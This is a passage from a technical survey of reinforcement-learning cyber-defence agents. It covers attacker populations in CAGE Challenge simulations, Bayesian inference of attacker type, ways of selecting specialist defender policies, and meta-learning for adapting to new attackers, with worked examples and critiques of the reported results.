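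Ten rounds that start from one policy on each side require 20 training runs, and the final table has 121 pairings to simulate. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, identify the repeated training of best responses as the main expense. To speed it up they use potential-based reward shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ scores how promising a state is, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The learner gets feedback sooner, but the extra terms cancel out over time in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Palmer and colleagues also let several learning methods supply responses, so that the result depends less on the weaknesses of one algorithm.

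Training also takes more computation when there are many possible actions. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any subset of the devices at once, so a network of 13 devices has 8,192 subsets to choose from. Its method builds up an action piece by piece and keeps the combinations with the highest learned value estimates. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that double oracle converges to an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact, but that computing an exact one is intractable in large cyber-defence games. Its method uses an approximate best response, stopping when training converges or reaches a fixed number of updates.

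With approximate responses, the process can stop too early because a weak attacker-training procedure finds no way past the defender, which makes exploitability look low. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a conference poster from October 2024, gives results for a BAE Systems method that samples defenders according to their equilibrium probabilities. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE Challenge 2 with a PPO attacker, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in another simulator, PrimAITE, with an attacker trained by a genetic algorithm.

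True exploitability cannot be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy for a gain of zero. The value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. That is encouraging for the defender, but it could also mean the attacker trained badly. Repeating the search with more seeds, a larger training budget and a different algorithm would help check for this.

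### Adding techniques that the simulator lacked

Self-play and double oracle can only combine actions that the simulator already contains. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the attacker in CAGE Challenge 2 new techniques, trained it to use them, and then retrained a defender against it.

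They began with Cardiff University's competition entry and a version of KEEP, both built to defend against B-line and Meander. They then added two attacker actions. One floods a machine's services with traffic, but the attacker cannot advance on that machine until it ends the flood. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

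No script existed for these techniques, so the attacker had to learn how to use them. The ordinary reward gives it little guidance for a long attack, so the researchers built a reward from a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a task into ordered stages and checks. In the scenarios with flooding, the attacker earns rewards first for flooding at least three machines as a distraction, then for moving from the User subnet to the Enterprise subnet, then for moving to the operational server, and finally for using Impact repeatedly. In the full version of the method, the attacker's policy also receives the current stage as an input.

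Each attacker trained with PPO for 500 rounds of 25 episodes, or 1.25 million steps, against a fixed defender. The researchers ran this training four times and kept the most successful attacker. The table shows the percentage of steps in which Impact succeeded, averaged over 1,000 episodes. B-line and Meander scored zero against both defenders.

| Attacker's techniques | Cardiff, ordinary reward | Cardiff, behaviour tree | KEEP, ordinary reward | KEEP, behaviour tree |
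|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

The ordinary reward would have made both defenders look much safer than they were. An attacker with a new strategy defeated Cardiff's defender using only the original techniques. KEEP lost control of the operational server only when the attacker had new techniques.

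The attackers were still not true best responses. Adding the flooding action cannot lower an attacker's best possible success rate against Cardiff's defender, because the attacker can choose not to use it. Yet the measured rate fell from 66% to 61% when the action was added, probably because the behaviour tree rewards flooding even when a direct attack would work better.

In the last step, the researchers retrained KEEP against a mixture of B-line, Meander and the learned attacker. They did not retrain Cardiff's defender because its hand-written rule for choosing a specialist did not fit the method. Each cell in the next table gives KEEP's average loss before and after retraining.

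| Attacker's techniques | Learned attacker | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.1 → 35.9 | 14.9 → 17.8 | 16.8 → 21.1 |
| With flooding | 392.4 → 21.3 | 14.9 → 19.1 | 16.8 → 21.5 |
| With stealthy exploit | 757.5 → 55.2 | 14.9 → 24.9 | 16.8 → 21.7 |
| With both | 894.1 → 39.7 | 14.9 → 21.2 | 16.8 → 18.8 |

Retraining removed at least 92% of the loss to the learned attacker in every scenario with a new technique. Impact still succeeded only in the scenario with just the stealthy exploit, where its success rate fell from 71% to 8%. The loss to the original attackers rose by between 2 and 10 points. Potteiger and colleagues call this change marginal. That is fair compared with the undefended loss of about 1,000 points, but in the worst case KEEP's loss to B-line grew by two-thirds.

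After retraining, KEEP was tested only against attackers it had faced during retraining. The scores show that it can learn to handle a new technique once an attacker uses it in training, without forgetting how to handle the older scripts. The study did not test KEEP against another attacker that uses the same techniques differently. It amounts to one round of a double oracle, without the step of training the next attacker. Training a new attacker against the retrained KEEP would show whether the defender learned to deal with flooding and stealthy exploits in general or only with one way of using them.

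### Does variety help against held-out attackers?

The most direct evidence comes from Molina-Markham and colleagues, who trained two defenders. One trained on varied tasks, including data theft and ransomware, but not on denial of service by a single flooding attacker. The other trained only on that attack. After 5 million training steps, both faced the flooding attack for 100 episodes on a network of 200 machines. The defender with varied training did better, so its transfer gap was negative.

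However, the varied training changed the size of the network and the difficulty of the tasks as well as the attackers, while the specialist faced a task of fixed difficulty from the start. The specialist may have learned slowly because it had no easier tasks to begin with. A fairer control would train on denial of service alone, with the same gradual rise in difficulty. The list of training goals also includes distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target, so the defender with varied training may have already faced an attack similar to the held-out one. The paper shows the results only in charts. When no attack was under way, the specialist gave users better service.

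The RandomMeander test by Wolk and colleagues is less informative about variety because all six of their learned defenders trained on both B-line and Meander, but it does allow a comparison between ways of using those two attackers. The two ensembles had the lowest total losses in the ordinary tests, but they did slightly worse than the single Transfer Learning network against RandomMeander. Transfer Learning, which trained on the attackers in sequence, also did better than Tuned PPO, which drew them at random and lost about 50% more. However, the networks also differed in their settings and software, and the test included only one trained version of each method.

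The comparison of one and two training attackers in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* cannot settle the question either, because the defender trained on both attackers was not tested against an unseen one. Miles's exploitability figures use a newly trained attacker, which makes them a harder test than a score against familiar scripts. But that attacker was trained by the same procedure as the earlier ones, and the poster does not include a defender trained on a simple random mixture of attackers for comparison.

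Experience in a UK defence research programme is consistent with the results of Molina-Markham and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme's projects typically used five or fewer networks or adversaries, and that this led to overfitting. In one project, defenders trained on 1, 5 or 20 networks faced the same population of attackers on 20 unseen networks, and those trained on more networks performed better. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment that varies the number of training attackers, with a fixed training budget and a specialist defender for each held-out attacker. So far, the case for training against varied attackers rests on one favourable test with an imperfect control and on an analogy with networks.

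### One simulator, one set of assumptions

A thousand simulated attackers may vary much less than their number suggests. They all choose from the same actions, trigger alerts through the same detection model and often pursue a goal set by one research team. Hammar and Stadler's attacker varies only its timing. The behaviour tree of Potteiger and colleagues reflects its designers' view of how an attack should unfold, and they acknowledge that building one takes expert knowledge. A defender could pass every test against such a population by relying on an assumption built into all the attackers, such as that a scan comes before every exploit.

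Parameterised attackers are a partial solution. Molina-Markham and colleagues vary the attacker's goal, the time between its actions and the amount of ordinary-looking activity it uses as cover. Varying these settings can produce combinations that nobody planned individually, and makes it harder for a defender to rely on alerts arriving at a fixed pace. The method still depends on someone having recognised that attackers vary in pace and disguise.

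Drawing on security experts' knowledge widens the range of attackers further. In the UK programme, researchers worked with security staff at the telecommunications company BT to design different attacker strategies, including the fastest route to a target, the stealthiest route and long-term hidden access. They turned each strategy into a separate reward and used reinforcement learning to find the actions. The attackers therefore had different goals, but the only actions available to them were finding, inspecting and exploiting devices.

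Generating attackers with a language model also reduces the dependence on a single designer. In the study by Masukawa and colleagues, the model that plans attacks can produce sequences that the simulator's developers did not write. However, it may repeat familiar attacks from its training data, and it is limited to the actions the simulator supports.

These methods vary attackers' behaviour more easily than their techniques, because someone has to program each new technique's effects, the traces it leaves and the defences that work against it, as Potteiger and colleagues did for flooding and stealthy exploits. Researchers could test whether training against varied attackers prepares a defender for anything outside its own simulator by leaving one technique out of training and having a different team implement it for the final test.

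## Recognising the attacker during an intrusion

Training against many attackers usually produces one policy that has to suit all of them. A defender can instead keep several policies and choose one once it identifies which attacker it faces. This relies on attacker inference, or estimating the attacker's type or next move from what the defender can observe.

### Evidence, timing and the cost of a wrong guess

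In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender has only its 52-bit observations and the record of its own actions to go on, and never sees the attacker's actions. Its own actions change what the alerts mean. A machine with no alerts may already be under the attacker's control, but after a Restore the same silence may mean the attacker has lost it. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, point out that the official evaluation leaves out the simulated users who cause false alerts. Inference is therefore easier there than on a working network.

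B-line exploits its first workstation one step after scanning it and gains root a step later. A defender that waits for three alerts before deciding which attacker it faces may therefore decide correctly but too late to protect that workstation.

How much a wrong guess hurts the defence depends on how badly each specialist does against the other's attacker. Foley and Highnam measured this in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first released in 2022). They used CAGE Challenge 1, which had the same network as its successor but gave both sides fewer actions.

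| Specialist | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B-line | 10.80 | 61.05 |
| Trained on Meander | 38.52 | 7.06 |

These figures form a complete score matrix, with a transfer gap of 27.7 points from Meander to B-line and 54.0 points from B-line to Meander. Both gaps are far larger than the few points estimated earlier for *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*. That estimate and these figures come from different challenges and network designs, so the size of the gap depends on more than the pair of attackers.

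The matrix also shows how sure a defender should be of the attacker's identity before it chooses a specialist. If p is the probability that the attacker is B-line, the expected loss is 10.80p + 61.05(1 − p) with the B-line specialist and 38.52p + 7.06(1 − p) with the Meander specialist. The B-line specialist has the lower expected loss only when p exceeds 66%. A defender that considers both attackers equally likely should start with the Meander specialist, because using the wrong specialist adds about twice as much loss against Meander as against B-line.

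### Bayes' rule over attacker types

Bayes' rule turns alerts into a probability for each attacker type:

P(c | o₁, …, oₜ) = P(c) · P(o₁, …, oₜ | c) / Σ P(k) · P(o₁, …, oₜ | k)

Here c is one type, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, and the sum runs over every type k on the defender's list. P(c) is the prior, the probability of the type before any alert arrives, and the left side is the posterior. The likelihood, P(o₁, …, oₜ | c), is the probability that this type would produce these observations, given the defender's own actions.

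In one scenario from Hammar and colleagues' study of CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker is equally likely to be B-line or Meander, so each has a prior of 50%. Suppose the defender does not interfere and the first alert is again for a scan of User2. The likelihoods below are invented, but they follow the two scripts and allow for some failed actions, missed alerts and false alarms.

| Alert | Probability under B-line | Probability under Meander | Posterior for Meander |
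|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of User2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Scan of a second workstation, one step later | 0.02 | 0.97 | 98.0% |
| Scan of a third workstation, one step later | 0.02 | 0.97 | 99.96% |

The first alert changes nothing, because both attackers are equally likely to start with User2. After the second alert, the posterior for Meander is

0.5 × 0.97 / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98

The third alert multiplies the odds by another 48.5. An exploit alert on User2 instead of the second scan would have moved the posterior about as far towards B-line.

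### An attacker outside the list

Sleepy-Meander, the variant that does nothing in half of its steps, is not on the defender's list. After scanning User2, it has a one-in-four chance of doing nothing for the next two steps. The same calculation then goes as follows.

| Observation | Probability under B-line | Probability under Meander | Posterior for B-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of User2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
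| No new alert | 0.05 | 0.02 | 71.4% |
| No new alert | 0.95 | 0.02 | 99.2% |

If the attacker were B-line, the first silence would mean that the sensors missed its exploit, and the second would be normal because escalating to root raises no alert. If it were the ordinary Meander, both silences would be surprising. The calculation therefore gives B-line a probability of over 99%, although the attacker is a slow version of Meander.

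The error comes from the denominator, which forces the probabilities of the listed types to add up to 100%. The posterior depends only on how well each type explains the alerts compared with the others, so it can be high for a type that explains them poorly. If a series of alerts has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under B-line and 1 in 100,000 under Meander, the posterior for B-line is still 99%.

More evidence can correct this mistake. If the attacker resumes activity and scans one more workstation in each of the next two steps, with the same likelihoods as before for each scan, the posterior for B-line falls to 71% and then to 5%. A defender that keeps updating would switch to the Meander specialist, but one that committed after four steps could not. Further alerts help less against an attacker that resembles neither type, such as one that logs in with stolen passwords, because the defender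 can still only choose between those two types.

### Rules that choose a policy from early alerts

Cardiff University's winning entry in CAGE Challenge 2 uses a hand-written rule to choose between two specialist defenders. Nyberg and Johnson explain that other hand-written parts limit the defender to useful actions and place decoys according to a plan the team found by searching the possible placements.

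A rule of this kind replaces the Bayes calculation with a fixed threshold, such as the two scanned hosts in Foley and colleagues' rule of thumb. It needs no training, and anyone can read it, but it can depend on details of the simulator unrelated to the attacker. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes a fault that made the defender's first observation show every machine as already scanned, so a rule that counts scanned machines would have to ignore that observation. The organisers fixed the fault in August 2022, after the competition closed, and Bates and colleagues retrained Cardiff's defender on the repaired version before using it as a baseline.

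Some comparisons with Cardiff's entry do not account for the need to identify the attacker. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) compares Cardiff's published competition scores with those of a defender named BF-PPO, whose strategies were trained separately on B-line and Meander. Cardiff's defender had to work out which attacker it faced in each episode, whereas each BF-PPO strategy met only the attacker it had trained on.

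### A learned controller

The defender that Foley and Highnam describe won CAGE Challenge 1 using a controller instead of a hand-written rule to choose between specialists. The researchers first trained one specialist on each attacker until its reward stopped improving, then trained the controller with reinforcement learning, using a random attacker in each episode. At every step, the controller picks the specialist that chooses the defensive action. The researchers compared the controller with a selector that knows which attacker is present and with one that chooses at random.

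| Selector | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 11.01 | 5.84 | 8.43 |
| Knows the attacker | 10.70 | 6.12 | 8.41 |
| Chooses at random | 41.68 | 33.52 | 37.60 |

The learned controller did as well as the selector that knew the attacker, so identifying B-line and Meander more accurately could hardly have improved the score. It did slightly better than that selector against Meander, by 0.28 points. The difference could be due to chance, but a controller can also gain by using the other specialist's action when it suits the situation.

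Random selection lost more points to B-line than either specialist did alone, including the one trained on Meander. If the random selector had kept one specialist for the whole episode, it would have lost about 25 points on average, halfway between the two specialists' losses, so it probably chose again at every step, as the learned controller does. Switching between two incompatible plans can evidently be worse than following the wrong plan throughout.

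The controller may need little memory. According to the documentation for a CAGE Challenge 1 entry with the same design, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the entry got its best results when its controller saw only one step of the simulation at a time. A single observation may be enough even if it cannot identify the attacker, because it contains traces of earlier events, such as past exploits, and the controller only has to pick the specialist with the better next action. It can change its choice one step later.

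The Alan Turing Institute's entry, which came second in CAGE Challenge 2, had a similar design. According to Nyberg and Johnson, its Meander specialist uses the standard observation, and its B-line specialist also sees the number of ports on each machine.

### One network that imitates the specialists

A classifier trained on labelled examples could identify the attacker so that the defender can switch to the matching specialist. In *A Generic Blue Agent Training Framework for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2024), Farooq and Kunz instead used labelled examples to train a single network to imitate two specialists. The finished defender therefore has no component that identifies the attacker or selects a policy.

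One study trained two specialist defenders in CAGE Challenge 2, one against the B-line attacker and one against Meander, for 100,000 steps each. It then ran each specialist against its own attacker, recorded 10,000 pairs of observations and actions, and trained a small neural network on the combined records to predict the action from the observation. The network can learn both responses if the specialists act differently in situations that look different. But when the same observation appears with two different actions, the network has to compromise between them.

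In *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*, Farooq and Kunz (2025) added a version that compresses the observation into 18 numbers before choosing an action. They also built selectors designed to choose the wrong specialist at a fixed rate. The table gives average losses over 100 episodes of 100 steps each. The row for a perfect selector is calculated from the specialists' scores.

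| Defender | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | 53.68 | 87.20 | 140.88 |
| Meander specialist | 64.30 | 58.66 | 122.96 |
| Perfect selector | 53.68 | 58.66 | 112.34 |
| Imitation network | 55.20 | 62.50 | 117.70 |
| Imitation network with compression | Chart only | Chart only | 110.90 |
| Selector, wrong 5% of the time | Chart only | Chart only | 117.60 |
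| Selector, wrong 10% of the time | Chart only | Chart only | 123.10 |
| Selector, wrong 20% of the time | Chart only | Chart only | 127.43 |

The plain imitation network matched a selector that is right 95% of the time. The version with compression did 1.4 points better than a perfect selector would have, but that difference is smaller than the sampling error. A single policy can therefore do about as well as explicit selection, at least against two known attackers.

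The specialists in this experiment were weak, which makes them easier to match. They lost three to four times as many points as Cardiff's full entry in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The researchers also retrained each specialist on the other attacker, and the results illustrate forgetting. After further training on B-line, the Meander specialist's loss to Meander rose from 58.66 to 137.20 points, while its loss to B-line fell by less than 3.

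### Working out the attacker's actions

In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) estimate each of the attacker's actions in CAGE Challenge 2. Their defender is a behaviour tree with some learned parts. They trained one model of the B-line attacker and another of the Meander attacker, each on 10,000 steps of simulation.

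Each model compares two consecutive observations, takes account of what the defender did in between, and estimates the attacker's action. Training has three stages:

1. One network compresses the attacker's unseen action into a short code. A second network has to predict the new observation from the old one, the defender's action and this code, so the code must capture whatever the attacker changed.
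2. Another network learns to produce the same codes.
3. A final network translates each code into a named action, a target machine and a subnet. It learns from the attacker's true actions, which the researchers extracted from the simulator for this purpose.

The models reconstruct the attacker's most recent action rather than predict its next one. The defender's existing strategy selector selects which of the two models to use, so this method still depends on an earlier classification of the attacker's type.

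The study includes RedSwitch, an attacker from earlier work by Potteiger and colleagues. It starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. A rule that commits early would choose the Meander specialist and keep it when B-line's direct attack began. Samaddar and colleagues tested their models on RedSwitch without further training. The last column counts the steps, out of 10,000, in which the attacker had root access on at least one machine.

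| Attacker | Accuracy by machine | Accuracy by subnet | Steps with root access |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% | 903 |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% | 82 |
| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% | 724 |

For RedSwitch, accuracy by machine falls between the figures for its two component attackers, as expected from a mixture. Accuracy by subnet is lower than for either, which suggests that the switch itself causes errors. The researchers found a similar pattern in the predicted observations and attribute it to states after the switch that did not occur in training.

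The models' inferences were most accurate for B-line, the attacker that held root access longest, so more accurate inference did not coincide with better defence. The researchers did not test whether the estimates improve the defender's score, and they leave using them to train better defenders to future work.

### FOE-Dreamer

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) connect what the defender infers about the attacker directly to its choice of action. They trained the defender on an emulated network of eight machines running real software, with scripted users who browse, log in and transfer files. Each episode has 100 five-second steps. The defender can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set up a decoy or wait.

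Both attackers are scripts that probe for decoys. Avoidant, the cautious one, leaves a machine as soon as a probe returns a suspicious result. Enticed, the opportunistic one, tolerates suspicious results when a valuable target is available. The right response to the same alerts depends on which attacker is present. A decoy is often enough to drive Avoidant away, so isolating the machine would disrupt users for little benefit. The defender may have to isolate the machine if the attacker is Enticed.

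The defender learns a world model, which predicts how the network will change, and trains mostly on episodes that this model generates. The model distinguishes the effects of the defender's actions from ordinary users' activity. A separate recurrent encoder, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, takes in a window of recent observations and defensive actions. It summarises them in an embedding, a short list of numbers that the policy receives as input.

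During training, two other networks use the embedding to predict the attacker's next action and next target. The testbed supplies the correct answers, and the prediction errors train the encoder. The defender never receives these answers as inputs, and after training it needs only the encoder. The networks are not trained to identify the attacker, but when the researchers plotted the embeddings, those for Avoidant and Enticed formed separate clusters.

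This approach has an advantage over a list of types. Many attackers could make the same next move, so the defender could usefully predict the move of an attacker it has not seen before. But the encoder was trained on only two scripts, and it may place any new attacker close to one of them.

The researchers removed parts of the defender to measure what those parts contribute. The table shows average losses over five training seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds. Rainbow is a standard reinforcement-learning method without a world model.

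| Defender | Loss to Avoidant | Loss to Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FOE-Dreamer | 48 ± 7 | 38 ± 5 |
| Without separate modelling of users | 62 ± 12 | 48 ± 11 |
| Without attacker inference as well | 78 ± 16 | 58 ± 14 |
| Rainbow | 102 ± 20 | 76 ± 17 |
| No defence | 178 ± 24 | 285 ± 32 |

Removing attacker inference lowered performance by 16 points against Avoidant and 10 against Enticed. Du and Kiekintveld attribute the larger effect to Avoidant's probing and withdrawing, which leaves the defender uncertain for longer. But with five seeds per version, the standard error of each difference is about 8 or 9 points if the runs are independent. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance variation in training.

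The experiment also measured the effect of removing attacker inference only in a defender that had already lost its separate model of user activity. The researchers did not remove attacker inference alone from the full defender, because information about the attacker's true actions also helps it tell attackers from users. The comparison with Rainbow provides little evidence about inference, since Rainbow also lacked the world model and never received the attacker's true actions during training.

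### Which designs have faced an unlisted attacker

Most of these studies test a defender only on the attackers that its designers prepared it for.

| Design | Test outside the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's fixed rule | Sleepy-B-line and Sleepy-Meander | Mistook Sleepy-Meander for B-line and lost far more points |
| Foley and Highnam's controller | None; only B-line, Meander and the inactive Sleep | Unknown |
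| Farooq and Kunz's imitation networks | None; rearranged networks with the same two attackers | Unknown |
| Samaddar and colleagues' attacker models | RedSwitch, which combines two known attackers | Accuracy measured, but not the benefit to the defence |
| FOE-Dreamer | None | Unknown; Du and Kiekintveld state that they have not demonstrated transfer to new types |

The only test of the full chain from alerts to inference to defensive action therefore ended in failure. That test used the simplest design, and the result may not hold for a controller that can revise its choice at every step. A direct comparison would take little work, since the code for the CAGE Challenge 1 controller is public and the sleepy attackers require only small changes to existing scripts.

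Nyberg and Johnson argue that developers should not assume that every form of attacker behaviour will be available during training. They trained their defender against Meander alone and kept B-line for testing. The defender does not try to identify the attacker. The published totals combine the results for both attackers, so they do not show the transfer gap.

### Falling back on a general policy

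A defender that is unsure about the attacker can abstain, meaning that it declines to choose a specialist and uses a general policy instead. The scores from Farooq and Kunz show when this pays. Suppose the plain imitation network is the general policy and p is the probability that the attacker is B-line. The lowest expected loss comes from

- the Meander specialist if p is below 30%
- the general policy if p is between 30% and 94%
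- the B-line specialist if p is above 94%.

The range for abstention is wide because the general policy does almost as well as the right specialist. It loses only 1.5 points more than the B-line specialist against B-line, and 3.8 more than the Meander specialist against Meander, while the wrong specialist loses 9 or 25 points more than the general policy. The right specialist's advantages are close to the sampling error, so the true range could be even wider. Stronger specialists would probably narrow the range.

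A defender that relies only on a posterior threshold can misidentify an attacker that is not on its list. With Sleepy-Meander, the posterior for B-line reached 99.2%, well above the limit for using the B-line specialist. The defender also has to check whether any listed type explains the alerts well, and it can use the denominator in Bayes' rule to do so. After the first scan, the denominator is 0.47 if two more scans follow, as with the ordinary Meander, but 0.024 if two silent steps follow. A defender that abstained below 0.03 would have used the general policy against Sleepy-Meander.

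The same check would raise false alarms, because the real B-line also produces two silent steps whenever the sensors miss its first exploit and nothing else sets off an alert. This happens in 4.75% of episodes under the invented likelihoods. The limit must also change during the episode, because a sequence of observations becomes less probable as it gets longer. One way to set it is to run the known attackers many times and record how low the value normally falls at each step.

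The behaviour tree of Samaddar and colleagues includes a basic form of abstention. If the defender has no learned model for the current attacker, a branch named PolicyNotFound records what happens for later analysis. The record could help developers train a new specialist after the attack, but the branch does not choose a defence during it.

A defender also needs to act sensibly before it has enough evidence to identify the attacker. Du and Kiekintveld observed that FOE-Dreamer sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while its encoder's identification of Avoidant was still uncertain, which disrupted users unnecessarily. The defender could use a general policy during this period and require strong evidence before each change of specialist. None of these studies tests that arrangement.

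The fallback is only as good as the general policy, and a policy trained only on B-line and Meander may fail against the same new attackers that confuse the selector. The graph-based defender tested on the sleepy attackers used a single policy and held up against Sleepy-Meander, but that attacker differs from the ordinary Meander only in speed.

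## Meta-learning and adapting after deployment

A defender that chooses between ready-made policies has no good choice when none suits the attacker. It could instead keep learning once the attack begins. Ordinary reinforcement learning is too slow for this, because training takes up to several million simulated steps and an episode of CAGE Challenge 2 lasts at most 100 steps. Meta-learning trains a defender against many attackers so that it adapts to a new one after little experience.

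*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies meta-learning to automated attackers, but its description of two nested loops also fits defenders. For a defender, the inner loop adapts the policy to a single task, meaning one attacker. The outer loop repeats this for many attackers and adjusts the inner loop's starting point so that the adapted policies perform better. The two main forms of meta-learning differ in whether they adapt the network's weights or its memory.

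If a defender adapts its weights to a held-out attacker, the test is no longer zero-shot. The tester should therefore state how much experience the defender had with that attacker and include the losses during adaptation in the results.

### Adapting the weights

The best-known gradient-based method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Let θ be the weights of the policy and L(θ, c) its expected loss against attacker c. The inner update takes a small step that reduces the loss to that attacker:

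θ′(c) = θ − α∇L(θ, c)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer update then changes the original weights to reduce the average loss after adaptation:

θ ← θ − β∇[average over c of L(θ′(c), c)]

where β is another step size. During training, the two updates alternate over many batches of attackers. After deployment, only the inner update remains.

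The outer gradient is expensive because θ′(c) itself depends on θ. By the chain rule, each attacker contributes

(I − α∇²L(θ, c)) · ∇L(θ′(c), c)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L holds the second derivatives of the loss. First-order versions of MAML leave out the bracket. A related method, Reptile, avoids second derivatives by taking several inner steps for each attacker and then moving θ towards the adapted weights.

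An invented example shows one round of training. The policy has one adjustable number, the threshold τ. The defender keeps a trust score for a user account, its estimate of the probability that the account's owner still controls it, and resets the account if the score falls to τ or below. The defender's loss against each attacker is 20 + 100(τ − b)², where b is the best threshold against that attacker. Both step sizes are 0.002, and training starts at τ = 0.4.

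| | Loud attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, b | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Loss at τ = 0.4 | 21.00 | 29.00 |
| Gradient at τ = 0.4 | 20 | −60 |
| Threshold after the inner update | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Loss after the inner update | 20.36 | 23.24 |
| Gradient at the new threshold | 12 | −36 |

For the stealthy attacker, the inner update moves the threshold from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.002 × (−60) = 0.52. This closes 5.76 points of the 9-point gap in loss between the defender and a specialist, whose loss would be 20. The gradients in the last row average −12, so the first-order outer update moves the starting threshold to 0.4 + 0.002 × 12 = 0.424. Full MAML multiplies both gradients by 0.6, the value of the bracket, so it moves the starting threshold to about 0.414.

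With more rounds, the starting threshold settles at 0.5. Ordinary training on an equal mixture of the two attackers would also end there, because their loss curves have the same shape. The whole benefit here comes from the inner update, which an ordinarily trained policy could also use. If one inner update helped more against one attacker than the other, meta-learning would find a different starting threshold, which could be closer to the best one for the attacker that adaptation handles slowly. A test of meta-learning therefore needs a control that starts from ordinary mixed training and receives the same updates.

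### Adapting through memory

In recurrent meta-learning, the weights stay fixed after training and the network's memory does the adapting. The standard example is RL², from 2016. At each step, a recurrent network updates its memory h from the latest observation o, its previous action a and the previous reward r:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The policy chooses its next action from its memory, hₜ. In training, the defender meets the same attacker for several episodes in a row and keeps its memory until the attacker changes. The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over the series, so the defender can benefit from using an early action to find out which attacker it faces.

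This form adapts at every step without calculating a gradient during an attack, but it can only use the ways of adapting it learned in training. Zhou and colleagues chose MAML for their attackers partly because its inner loop is an ordinary policy update, which under certain assumptions can improve the policy even on a task outside the training range.

RL², as described, needs the reward as an input. A designer can instead train the network to rely on observations and actions alone, as FOE-Dreamer's encoder does.

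### Tests of adaptation in defenders

Two early studies applied gradient-based meta-learning to defence. *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks* (Li and Zheng, 2022) studied a defender that keeps changing a system's configuration. *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy* (Ge, Li and Zhu, 2023) studied zero-trust defence, which keeps reassessing every account instead of trusting those already inside the network. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) tested ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing policy) in CAGE Challenge 4.

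| Study | Training attackers | Held-out attackers | Adaptation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zheng | Random strengths, with two ways of choosing targets | Two attackers based on vulnerability data | 100 steps | A specialist in one of the two |
| Ge and colleagues | 1,000 samples from a range of attackers | New samples from the same range | One inner update | One fixed threshold |
| *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* | One version of the finite-state script | Three other versions | Short fine-tuning, then full training of one component | The same design trained from scratch on each attacker |

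Only Li and Zheng compared a meta-learned defender with a conventional specialist on an attacker the specialist had not trained against. Their system is a web application that can use Python or PHP and a protected or unprotected database, giving four configurations. At each step, the defender picks a configuration and the attacker picks one to attack. The attack can succeed only if the two choices match. The defender incurs a penalty for each successful attack and each change of configuration.

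The test attackers were a "mainstream hacker", who can exploit many weaknesses for moderate damage, and a "database hacker", who does severe damage but cannot harm a protected database. Li and Zheng based both attackers' strengths on a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Training ran for 100 rounds, each with 20 sampled attackers and 100 simulated steps per attacker, or 200,000 steps in total.

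Li and Zheng compared the meta-learned defender with a specialist trained on the mainstream hacker. The specialist did best against that attacker, with the meta-learned defender close behind, but it did badly against the database hacker, where the meta-learned defender lost much less. The paper shows these losses only in charts. A specialist in the database hacker could lose almost nothing by staying on a protected configuration, so nearly all of the meta-learned defender's loss to that attacker is a transfer gap. Li and Zheng also report that adapting was about 10 times faster than training a new policy from scratch to a similar level.

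The test attackers were new only in a limited sense. Training drew success rates and damage from the full range of possible scores, and both test attackers chose their targets by a method that also appeared in training, so the experiment tested interpolation. Against the mainstream hacker, the policy was already close to optimal before it adapted, which means that much of the benefit there came from varied training. The experiment had no control that received the same varied training and updates without meta-learning.

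### One update to a trust threshold

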